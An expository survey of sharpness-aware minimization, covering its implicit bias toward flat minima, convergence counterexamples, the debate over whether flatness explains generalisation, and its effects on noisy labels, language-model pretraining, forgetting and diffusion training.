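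Now suppose the bowl is one slice through a valley whose steepness $\lambda(s)$ varies with the position $s$ along the floor, so that the loss is $\frac12\lambda(s)x^2$. SAM computes its gradient at about $x=\pm\rho$, up the side of the valley, where the slope along $s$ is $\frac12\rho^2\lambda'(s)$. Every update therefore moves the parameters a little towards the flatter part of the valley, even though the loss is zero everywhere along the floor.

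In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved that this happens for a broad class of losses. They also compared three objectives from the derivation of SAM and found that each favours a different kind of minimum when the radius is small.

| Objective | Minimum it favours |
|---|---|
| Highest loss within distance $\rho$ | Smallest value of the largest Hessian eigenvalue |
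| Loss after a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient | Smallest value of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
| Average loss after a random step of length $\rho$ | Smallest Hessian trace |

SAM's designers aimed to minimise the first objective and approximated it with the second. Exact gradient descent on the second can lower it by turning the gradient towards the flattest direction, where a step raises the loss least. But SAM drops the Hessian term from that objective's gradient, which turns the gradient towards the steepest direction instead. The effects of the two approximations happen to cancel, so full-batch SAM reduces the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, as its designers intended. This may help explain why Foret and colleagues got a higher test error when they restored the Hessian term.

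With one example per batch, SAM reduces the Hessian trace. At a perfect fit with squared loss and a single output, each example's Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. SAM lowers that eigenvalue for each example in turn, and the trace of the full Hessian is the average of these eigenvalues. Wen and colleagues checked both predictions on a loss with four parameters, $F_1x_3^2+F_2x_4^2$, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $F_1$ is always larger than $F_2$. Full-batch SAM found the minimum with the smallest $F_1$, and single-example SAM found the one with the smallest $F_1+F_2$.

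The proofs assume that the minima form a smooth connected set and that both the radius and the learning rate are small. Moving along the valley takes on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, which is 4,000 for a learning rate of 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, up to an unknown constant. A more serious limitation is that the gradient need not line up with the steepest direction when batches contain more than one example but not the whole dataset, as in ordinary training. The usual classification loss also approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so it has no finite minima to move along.

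### SAM may not reach a minimum at all

The bouncing that moves SAM along a valley also keeps it from settling at a minimum. In the bowl, a lower learning rate makes the bounces smaller. Si and Yun proved that full-batch SAM converges to the minimum of any smooth, strongly convex loss if the learning rate is chosen to suit the number of training steps, $T$. The gap between the loss and its minimum then shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas with gradient descent it shrinks exponentially.

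For losses with several valleys, they could only guarantee that the average squared gradient falls to at most $\beta^2\rho^2$, where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the curvature. They also used a sine wave with valleys $1.2\rho$ apart to show that a term of this kind is unavoidable. SAM stops on a slope, $0.2\rho$ from the nearest minimum, because the perturbation from there lands exactly at the bottom of a neighbouring valley, where the gradient is zero and so the update is too.

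When SAM is run on batches, it can get stuck away from the minimum even if the average loss is a simple quadratic. In one of Si and Yun's examples, the average loss is $\beta x^2/10$, which has its minimum at zero, but two thirds of the batches have a loss shaped like a hill with its top at $7\rho/6$. From any point within $\rho$ of the top, an uphill perturbation of length $\rho$ overshoots to the far side, where the downhill direction points away from the starting point. SAM then steps in that direction from the starting point, which moves it towards the hilltop. Once SAM is between $\rho/6$ and $13\rho/6$, it never leaves. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Si and Yun constructed cases where the gap between SAM's loss and the best loss is arbitrarily large.

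These examples are deliberately constructed worst cases. The classifiers that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with SAM and compared for sharpness all reached zero training error. The examples still show that proofs for simplified SAM, or for SAM with a radius that shrinks during training, may not apply to the version people use.

### Preventing the network from learning noise

The results so far concern smooth losses. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a network for which the Hessian explains little, because its ReLU units switch on and off abruptly. In each artificial image, one patch contains a fixed signal $\mu$, multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other patches contain $d$-dimensional random noise $\xi$. The network can fit the training set by learning the signal or by learning each image's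 noise, but only the signal helps on new images.

A two-layer convolutional network trained with SGD provably generalises well if the signal is strong enough and badly if it is too weak, although it fits the training data in both cases. The required signal strength grows as $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the dimension, so it doubles when $d$ goes from 1,000 to 16,000. With SAM, the required strength hardly depends on $d$.

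The reason is that, early in training, SAM's perturbation can turn off units that respond to noise. Suppose a unit responds to the noise in one training image, and strengthening that response would lower the loss. The perturbation raises the loss, so it weakens the response. High-dimensional noise vectors are long, which makes the change large enough to turn the unit off for that image. The gradient at the perturbed point then doesn't push the unit to fit the noise further. The signal vector is much shorter, so the unit's response to the signal stays mostly intact. Experiments with 20 training images and between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions agreed with the theory.

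The theorem covers a training run that starts with SAM and finishes with SGD. If the same mechanism explains SAM's gains on ordinary image datasets, using SAM only early in training should be enough to get them.

### A few epochs at the end

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and switched to SAM at different points, keeping the starting parameters, batch order and other settings the same. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue dropped to about the same level. In a 200-epoch run, five epochs of SAM add only about 2.5% to the computation.

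When they reversed the order, using SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, there was still a substantial gap to full SAM. Chen and colleagues' mechanism is therefore unlikely to be the main source of SAM's gains on these datasets. It could still matter where labels are noisy or the signal is weak, which these experiments did not test.

Zhou and colleagues explain the late effect in two phases. First, the parameters leave the minimum that SGD has found exponentially fast, because it is unstable under SAM. They stay in the same valley because the loss surface is less curved higher up. They then settle quickly at a flatter minimum. Consistent with this, the loss showed no barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions.

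The instability argument gives a limit on how sharp a stable minimum can be. Let $h$ be the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues, $B$ the batch size and $\kappa$ a constant that describes how closely the gradient noise lines up with the curvature. For a minimum to be stable under SGD, $h$ can be at most $B/(\eta^2\kappa)$. Under simplified SAM the condition is

$$h\left(1+\frac{\rho^2\kappa}{B}\,h\right)\le\frac{B}{\eta^2\kappa}.$$

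The ratio of SAM's limit to SGD's depends only on $\rho/\eta$. The largest stable $h$ under SAM is 62% of its value under SGD when $\rho = \eta$, and about 10% when $\rho = 10\eta$.

This explains the flatter minimum better than it explains the lower test error. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that SAM's two gradients come from independent batches. Xie and colleagues found that using independent batches in practice can make SAM worse than ordinary training, so the theory may omit the part of SAM that improves accuracy.

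### Solutions that share structure between examples

A stability argument can also take into account how the curvature is spread across examples. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, used a quantity called coherence. If $H_i$ is the Hessian for example $i$, they form a matrix with entries

$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H_iH_j)}$$

and divide its largest eigenvalue by the largest eigenvalue of any single $H_i$. If every example has the same curvature in one shared direction, the coherence equals the number of examples. If each has its curvature in a direction of its own, it is 1.

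For a two-layer ReLU network, Chang and Khanna define a memorising solution as one in which every training example activates its own hidden unit. They prove that a solution is memorising exactly when $S$ is zero off the diagonal. They also construct a family of solutions that fit the same data and have the same Hessian trace but use different numbers of input features. Each extra feature roughly halves the theoretical bound on the largest eigenvalue of $S$. Since higher coherence makes a minimum more stable under SGD, simpler solutions, which use fewer features, are more stable than equally flat but more complicated ones. SAM tightens the stability condition and, according to the theory, strengthens the preference for simpler solutions. Adding random noise to the parameters doesn't change the condition, which is consistent with the noise's small effect on CIFAR.

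Their measurements on trained two-layer networks support only part of this.

| Training | Coherence | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace | Effective rank of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 133.9 | 6.8 | 52.0 | 6.2 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.05$ | 90.3 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 6.0 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 65.7 | 3.8 | 29.1 | 5.6 |

SAM found flatter solutions, and the effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to describe 90% of the variation in the features, fell slightly. Coherence fell by half, although the theory predicts that SAM should favour more coherent solutions. Chang and Khanna take the lower coherence and rank as a sign of more compact features. A simpler reading is that a flatter minimum needs less coherence to be stable, in which case these results reflect SAM's preference for flatness and don't test whether it also prefers shared structure. The analysis also approximates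 the loss as quadratic around a minimum, so it can identify solutions that training would move away from, but can't predict which of the remaining ones it will reach.

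## Whether flatness explains better generalisation

SAM usually finds flatter solutions than ordinary training, and on image classifiers it usually improves accuracy. Flatness may cause the improvement, but a training setting such as the learning rate could affect both flatness and accuracy, or SAM could improve accuracy in some other way and flatten the solution as a side effect. Correlations between sharpness and test error can't distinguish these explanations on their own, so researchers have also built counterexamples and studied the components of SAM's update separately.

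### Sharpness across thousands of classifiers

Flatness did well in a large early comparison. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested how well over 40 quantities predicted the generalisation gap. Their main set had 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Like Bisla and colleagues, they trained every network to a loss of about 0.01.

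Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and the score is the average over all pairs. A measure can do well on this score by tracking a single setting. For example, one that tracked a network's depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get 0.36. They therefore also computed the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this controlled score.

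| Measure | Overall | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to parameter size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Bound based on ordinary worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Length of the parameter vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
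| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure depends on how far the parameters can move in the worst direction, relative to their sizes, before the training error reaches 10%. It ranked 74% of pairs correctly and beat the slightly noisy copy of the true gap on the controlled score. It worked well when depth, learning rate or weight decay varied (0.74 to 0.82) but poorly when dropout varied (0.15).

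Jiang and colleagues also tried to rule out training settings as a common cause of sharpness and the generalisation gap. After they accounted for any two of the seven settings, knowing which of two networks was sharper still removed at least 5.4% of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap. That was more than for any other measure, but it is a small share, and the seven settings together could still explain the relationship.

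Averages can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures across many experimental conditions. Each measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made the more basic objection that sharpness depends on how the parameters represent a function, while generalisation depends only on the function. They used the same rescaling of neighbouring layers that adaptive SAM corrects for. This rescaling leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged because $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for any positive $\alpha$.

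Take the smallest such network, $f(x)=b\max(0,ax)$, with one training example $x=1$, $y=1$ and loss $\frac12(f(1)-1)^2$. The weights $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both give $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, so they make the same prediction for every input. At a perfect fit the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue, as in Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter model, is $a^2+b^2$. That is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. Within a radius of 0.05, the highest loss is 0.0026 around the first pair and 0.125 around the second, because a change of 0.05 in $b$ now has ten times the effect on the output.

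Dinh and colleagues proved that one can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large in this way at any minimum where the Hessian is nonzero. In deep networks, one can raise many of the eigenvalues at once. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber originally defined flatness as the size of the region where the loss stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network that region has infinite volume around every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

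Other parameterisations let one make a solution look either sharper or flatter without changing the function. Weight normalisation, for example, stores a weight vector as a length $s$ and a vector $v$ that supplies only the direction. Lengthening $v$ reduces the curvature with respect to $v$ but leaves the function unchanged, so a solution that generalises badly can be made to look flat by this measure. Sensitivity to inputs has a similar weakness, because it depends on how one preprocesses the data.

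The objection refutes the claim that a good solution has to be flat, but it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches such lopsided solutions. In the two-weight example, gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so training from $a=b=0.5$ ends at $(1,1)$, far from $(10,0.1)$. Sharpness could still help predict generalisation among the solutions that training does reach.

### Scale-invariant sharpness in larger models

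The usual reply is to measure each parameter's change relative to its size, as adaptive SAM does. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying entry $(i,j)$ of the Hessian by $\lvert\theta_i\rvert\lvert\theta_j\rvert$. In the example, both pairs of weights then give the same matrix, whose entries are all 1 and whose largest eigenvalue is 2. The best measure in Jiang and colleagues' comparison also accounted for parameter size.

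Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this adaptive sharpness on larger models. But once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a constant above 1 lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any predicted class. They therefore measured sharpness both with the raw outputs and after dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation.

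They looked for a correlation between sharpness and test error, and also for the weaker pattern in which the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too. They found neither:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation was near zero with normalised outputs. With raw outputs it was negative, so the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
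- They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best ones. On three test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, sharper models did better.
- Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one of the test sets their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, so there were large differences to predict.

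Some of the large models had not reached a very low training loss, which could have hidden a relation between sharpness and test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with the other. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

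Higher learning rates did give flatter solutions, which could explain why the relation between sharpness and generalisation changes between tasks. When a ResNet trains from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so flat solutions do better. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high rate damages features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so flat solutions do worse on unusual images. In both cases, the learning rate could affect both sharpness and accuracy without sharpness itself affecting accuracy.

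These results rule out flatness as a general predictor of test error, but flatness could still lower it. Data augmentation, for instance, can lower test error while making the loss sharper, which would hide a benefit of flatness in a collection of models trained in different ways. The strong correlations within groups of ResNets fit this explanation, although the learning rate also varied within those groups. Andriushchenko and colleagues show in a diagonal linear network that the best sharpness measure depends on whether the true solution is sparse, so a single measure may not work for all data.

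### Flat solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), who had earlier proved which kinds of sharpness SAM reduces, asked whether the flattest solutions always generalise, even if sharp ones can too. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, they studied two-layer ReLU networks on a simple artificial task. An input has $d$ coordinates, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. A network generalises if it learns this rule and ignores the other coordinates.

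One study measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and trained with SAM on one example at a time, which favours a small trace. Whether flatness explained better generalisation depended on small details of the network.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does the SAM-trained network generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
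| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted input. To see why it matters, consider a network with biases that fits an example $x$ with label $y$. Let $h_j$ be the output of each active hidden unit, $v_j$ its outgoing weight, and $x'$ the input with an extra 1 appended for the bias. Then

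$$\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2=\lVert x'\rVert^2\sum_j v_j^2+\sum_j h_j^2\;\ge\;2\lVert x'\rVert\,\Big|\sum_j v_jh_j\Big|=2\lVert x'\rVert\,\lvert y\rvert.$$

At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace is twice the average of the left-hand side over the training examples. The lower bound on the right-hand side depends only on the example and its label, so it is the same whether or not the network has found the rule. With $d=30$, every perfect fit has a trace of at least about 22.3.

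At least two very different networks reach this limit, so both are as flat as a perfect fit can be. One has four active units, one for each combination of the first two coordinates, and is right on every possible input. The other has a separate unit for each training example and outputs zero for everything else, so with 100 training examples it fails on all of the other billion or so possible inputs.

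The second construction needs biases, because they let a unit respond to only one corner of the input space. A unit without a bias responds to about half of all inputs, so it can't easily single out one example. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest networks without biases generalise with a number of training examples roughly proportional to $d$.

They then trained networks with $d=30$ and 100 examples. In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its test performance began to fall after 4,000 epochs. SAM also failed when a smooth activation function replaced ReLU, so lowering sharpness did not help generalisation in these networks and may have harmed it.

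The network with layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden activations to a fixed length, is the most puzzling case. Memorising and generalising solutions can again be equally flat, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something in the training process other than flatness must have led SAM to that solution. Chang and Khanna's idea that SAM tends to find solutions with shared structure could explain this, but their measurements did not confirm it.

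These results show that low sharpness doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even for solutions that SAM reaches by ordinary training. But they come from tiny networks on an artificial task, so we can't infer from them how often deep networks on real images behave this way.

### Why SAM helps when labels are wrong

Flatness at the end of training is an especially poor explanation for SAM's gains with noisy labels. When some labels are wrong, test accuracy peaks well before the loss converges, then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) therefore compared peak test accuracy. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a ResNet-18 peaked at 52.5% with SGD and 69.5% with a version of SAM that computes a separate perturbation for each example.

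The gain again depends on the set-up. In *ASAM* (2021), which also reports the highest accuracy reached, SAM raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 87.7% to 90.6% with 40% noise, but only from 68.4% to 69.9% with 80% noise.

Baek and colleagues explain SAM's benefit by the order in which the network learns examples. Correctly labelled examples are consistent with each other, so they dominate the gradient early in training and the network fits them first. As their loss falls, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled examples dominate instead. The network does best if it fits most of the correctly labelled examples before this happens, and SAM gives it more time to do so.

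To find out how, they split the gradient for one example into two factors. For a binary classifier with output $f$ and label $t=\pm1$,

$$-\nabla_\theta\ell=t\,\sigma(-tf)\;\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-tf)$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and it determines how much weight the example gets. The other factor, the Jacobian $\nabla_\theta f$, describes how the output changes with the parameters.

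In a linear model the Jacobian is the input, so SAM can only change each example's weight, which becomes $\sigma(-tf+\rho\lVert x\rVert)$. When $\rho\lVert x\rVert=1$, SAM raises the weight of a well-classified example with $tf=3$ from 0.047 to 0.119, a factor of about 2.5, but raises the weight of a badly misclassified example with $tf=-3$ only from 0.953 to 0.982. SAM thus keeps clean examples influential after the model has fitted them.

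SAM also increases the weight of clean examples in deep networks, but Baek and colleagues applied the perturbation to one factor at a time and found that this extra weight mattered little.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM's perturbation in the weight only | 54.1% |
| SAM's perturbation in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8% |

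Almost all of the gain came from the Jacobian. In a two-layer linear network, perturbing the Jacobian is roughly equivalent to penalising the size of the hidden activations and of the last layer's weights. Adding such penalties to SGD recovered about half of the gain (last row of the table). Baek and colleagues suggest that small activations and weights keep the outputs small, so clean examples still have some loss after the network classifies them correctly, and mislabelled ones can't reach a very high loss.

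This part of the explanation probably doesn't extend to clean data. Without label noise, the same penalties improved SGD by about 1 point, while SAM improved it by 8. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead attributes the robustness to SAM reducing the influence of mislabelled examples, and reports that removing this effect makes SAM less robust. Both accounts rely on what happens during training, and neither needs the final solution to be flat.

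### Why plain SAM disappoints in language modelling

In language models too, reducing sharpness does not always improve performance. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports that SAM improved fine-tuning results for public checkpoints of four sizes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, by Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), reports that SAM usually did slightly worse there than AdamW, the standard optimiser, despite using twice the computation. SAM was harmful even at the smallest radius they tried, 0.1, and results quickly got worse at larger radii.

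They traced the problem to the two parts of the Hessian that Dauphin and colleagues distinguish. SAM's approximate penalty on the gradient norm can shrink the gradient by changing either the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits (the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities) or the Jacobian, which depends on the function the network computes. The first route corresponds to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian and the second to the network's own curvature.

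The first route lets a model lower its sharpness just by becoming overconfident. For a token with predicted probability $p$, the curvature of the loss with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, whether or not the token is correct.

In vision transformers, the two routes contributed about equally to the penalty's gradient for most of training, while in language models the logit route accounted for nearly all of it. The two contributions usually pointed in partly opposite directions, so following one could work against the other.

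Singh and colleagues' repair, Functional-SAM, keeps only the second route. Let $J(\theta)$ be the Jacobian, $e(\theta)$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, and $\hat\delta$ SAM's usual perturbation. The two methods use the gradients

$$\text{SAM: } J(\theta+\hat\delta)^\top e(\theta+\hat\delta),\qquad \text{Functional-SAM: } J(\theta+\hat\delta)^\top e(\theta).$$

This is the Jacobian-only update that Baek and colleagues tested on noisy labels, except that it uses one perturbation per batch. Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which rescales the perturbation using the statistics AdamW already keeps for each parameter. The two changes worked best together. The table shows results for a model with 24 million parameters.

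| Method | Validation loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had the worst loss, even though its largest eigenvalue was by far the lowest. The trace predicts loss slightly better, since the best model has the lowest trace, but SAM also has a lower trace than AdamW despite its higher loss. How a method lowers sharpness seems to matter more here than how much.

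The repaired method beat AdamW at every size up to 1.2 billion parameters, where the loss was 2.61 against 2.63, a gap far larger than the differences between random seeds. However, both methods ran for the same number of steps, and the repaired method still computes two gradients per step. At 118 million parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.28 to 3.25 in runs of 10,000 steps. AdamW alone reached 3.12 in separate runs about 1.8 times as long. For the same compute, training longer with AdamW would probably have lowered the loss more.

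Flatness should also help little here because the models saw each batch of text only once, which left them almost no opportunity to overfit and hardly any generalisation gap to close. SAM's largest gains on images came where overfitting was severe. The improvement from Functional-SAM is therefore hard to attribute to better generalisation in the usual sense, and may reflect more effective optimisation.

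### Flatness and later changes to the parameters

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on new tasks, and often quantise it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Both change the parameters, so flatness matters more directly here than in the argument about training and test data. If the pretraining gradient is small at the starting point, a change $\Delta$ in the parameters raises the pretraining loss by about $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

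Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. SAM again gave a pretraining loss similar to or worse than AdamW's, but after fine-tuning, the SAM models had lost less of what they had learned in pretraining. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on computer code. When compared at the same loss on the code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

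The SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so they were not simply less trained. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final learning-rate decay should also lead to flatter solutions, and both reduced forgetting, even where they made the pretraining loss worse. The SAM models were also less sensitive to random noise in their parameters. These results are better evidence for flatness than the correlations with test error. However, the formula holds only for small changes, and the curvature that matters is in the direction of fine-tuning, which nobody knows during pretraining.

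Using SAM throughout pretraining would double the compute required, so Watts and colleagues also tried it for a short final phase. They took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. Compared with the standard recipe for that phase, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 40% after quantisation to 4 bits.

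## How a denoising loss differs from a classification loss

SAM helped image classifiers most where ordinary training overfitted badly, and usually did not help in language-model pretraining, which leaves almost no generalisation gap. Diffusion training does not closely resemble either case, because a diffusion model may see each training image hundreds of times but never with the same noise, and even a perfect model has a loss well above zero.

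### The loss has a floor

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so no network can predict the noise exactly. In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that if a network predicts the clean image, its lowest possible loss at each noise level is the average variance of the clean image given the noisy one. This minimum depends on the data and the noise level but not on the network. For the training images of CIFAR-10 and two larger datasets, they estimated that the minimum is close to zero up to a critical noise level, then rises quickly and levels off at the variance of the dataset.

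A model with one parameter shows what the floor means for SAM and GR. (The calculation follows from the definitions and does not come from a published paper.) Let the data be a single number $x_0$ with a standard normal distribution, and let $q$ be the remaining share of signal, previously written $\bar\alpha_t$. The noised point is $x_t=\sqrt q\,x_0+\sqrt{1-q}\,\epsilon$, which also has variance 1. If the model predicts the noise as $a x_t$, its loss is

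$$L(a)=\mathbb E(\epsilon-ax_t)^2=1-2a\sqrt{1-q}+a^2.$$

The loss is smallest at $a^*=\sqrt{1-q}$, where it equals $q$, and its curvature is 2 everywhere. At this optimum, the remaining error $r=\epsilon-a^*x_t$ has variance $q$ and is independent of $x_t$. The gradient for one example is $-2x_tr$, so it has mean zero and variance $4q$.

In a classifier that fits every training example, the gradients of the individual examples all shrink towards zero. With a denoising loss, they stay large at the optimum and cancel when averaged. Suppose the loss at a distance $d$ from the optimum is $q+d^2$, where $q$ is its floor. The average gradient is then $2d$, and the noise in the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{q/B}$. The noise therefore outweighs the average gradient once $d^2$ falls below $q/B$, which means the loss is within a fraction $1/B$ of its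 floor. With 128 examples per batch, this happens when the loss is within 0.8% of the floor.

SAM's perturbation has a fixed length and follows the batch gradient, so near the optimum it follows the sampling noise. With $q=0.5$, $B=128$ and a radius of 0.05, the batch gradient at the optimum has a typical size of 0.10 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. SAM moves 0.05 in that direction, where the gradient is larger by about $2\times0.05=0.10$. This roughly doubles the size of the update and nearly triples its variance. The average update is still zero, so the best value of $a$ doesn't change. SAM also strengthens the pull back towards the optimum when $a$ drifts away, but by a smaller factor than it raises the variance, so with a small learning rate $a$ fluctuates more than under ordinary training.

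A gradient penalty computed on batches also mostly measures noise. The average squared batch gradient is

$$4d^2+\frac{4q+8d^2}{B}.$$

At $d=0.02$, with the same $q$ and $B$, about 90% of this comes from the variation between examples. The $4q/B$ term doesn't depend on $a$, so training can't remove it.

With more parameters, the penalty can do something useful. Let $J$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Each example then has gradient $-2J^\top r$. At the population optimum, the errors average zero for every noisy input, so the network's own curvature drops out of the Hessian, leaving $H=2\,\mathbb E[J^\top J]$. If the errors also have the same variance $v$ in every output and are uncorrelated, the covariance $V$ of the example gradients satisfies

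$$\mathrm{Tr}(V)=2v\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

In the one-parameter model, this gives $2\times q\times2=4q$, as before. Penalising batch gradients near the optimum therefore amounts to penalising the Hessian trace. This penalty vanishes at a perfect fit, but the loss floor keeps it active at the end of diffusion training. This is a reason to expect GR, or SAM with small groups, to have more influence at that stage. However, the product $v\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ also falls if the errors get smaller, which on a finite training set can mean memorisation.

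### The exact minimiser copies the training set

The floor for the true distribution is higher than the floor for a finite training set. With only $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the noise prediction with the smallest possible average loss has a closed form, which Baptista and colleagues derive as a score:

$$\epsilon^*(x,t)=\frac{x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

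The best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for images nearer the noisy one. At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the single nearest image.

For example, suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added without rescaling the image. The best guess at the clean value, given a noisy value $x$, is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For $x=0.5$, this is 0.46 when $\sigma=1$ but 0.99997 when $\sigma=0.3$. As the noise falls during deterministic sampling, every positive starting value ends at +1, every negative one ends at −1, and a starting value of exactly zero stays at zero.

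Baptista and colleagues proved a similar result for real datasets but could not rule out paths that end on a boundary between the regions nearest to different training images. They conjectured that such paths have probability zero. Liu and Zuazua (2025) proved this in *A PDE Perspective on Generative Diffusion Models* for noise added without rescaling, so in that case almost every starting point leads to a training image. The model may produce some training images more often than others, depending on the distribution of starting points.

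If the two pixel values came from a standard normal distribution, the best guess for the whole population would be $x/(1+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.3$, the training loss is 0.083 for this function and about 0.0013 for the memorising function. A network that has learned the population function can still lower its training loss by a factor of about 60, but only by memorising training examples.

*Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the denoising loss with supervised learning. A large classifier or regression model can fit its training data in many ways, some of which generalise well. Over unrestricted functions, the empirical denoising loss has only one minimiser, which memorises the training data. A diffusion model that produces new images therefore cannot have fully minimised its training loss, or its sampler must have followed the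 learned score inexactly.

Theories of SAM's implicit bias mostly concern how it chooses between solutions that fit the data equally well. In a diffusion model, different parameters can represent the same memorising function, but choosing flatter ones would not make the model produce anything new. To help, SAM would have to keep the network away from that function, or at least slow its approach.

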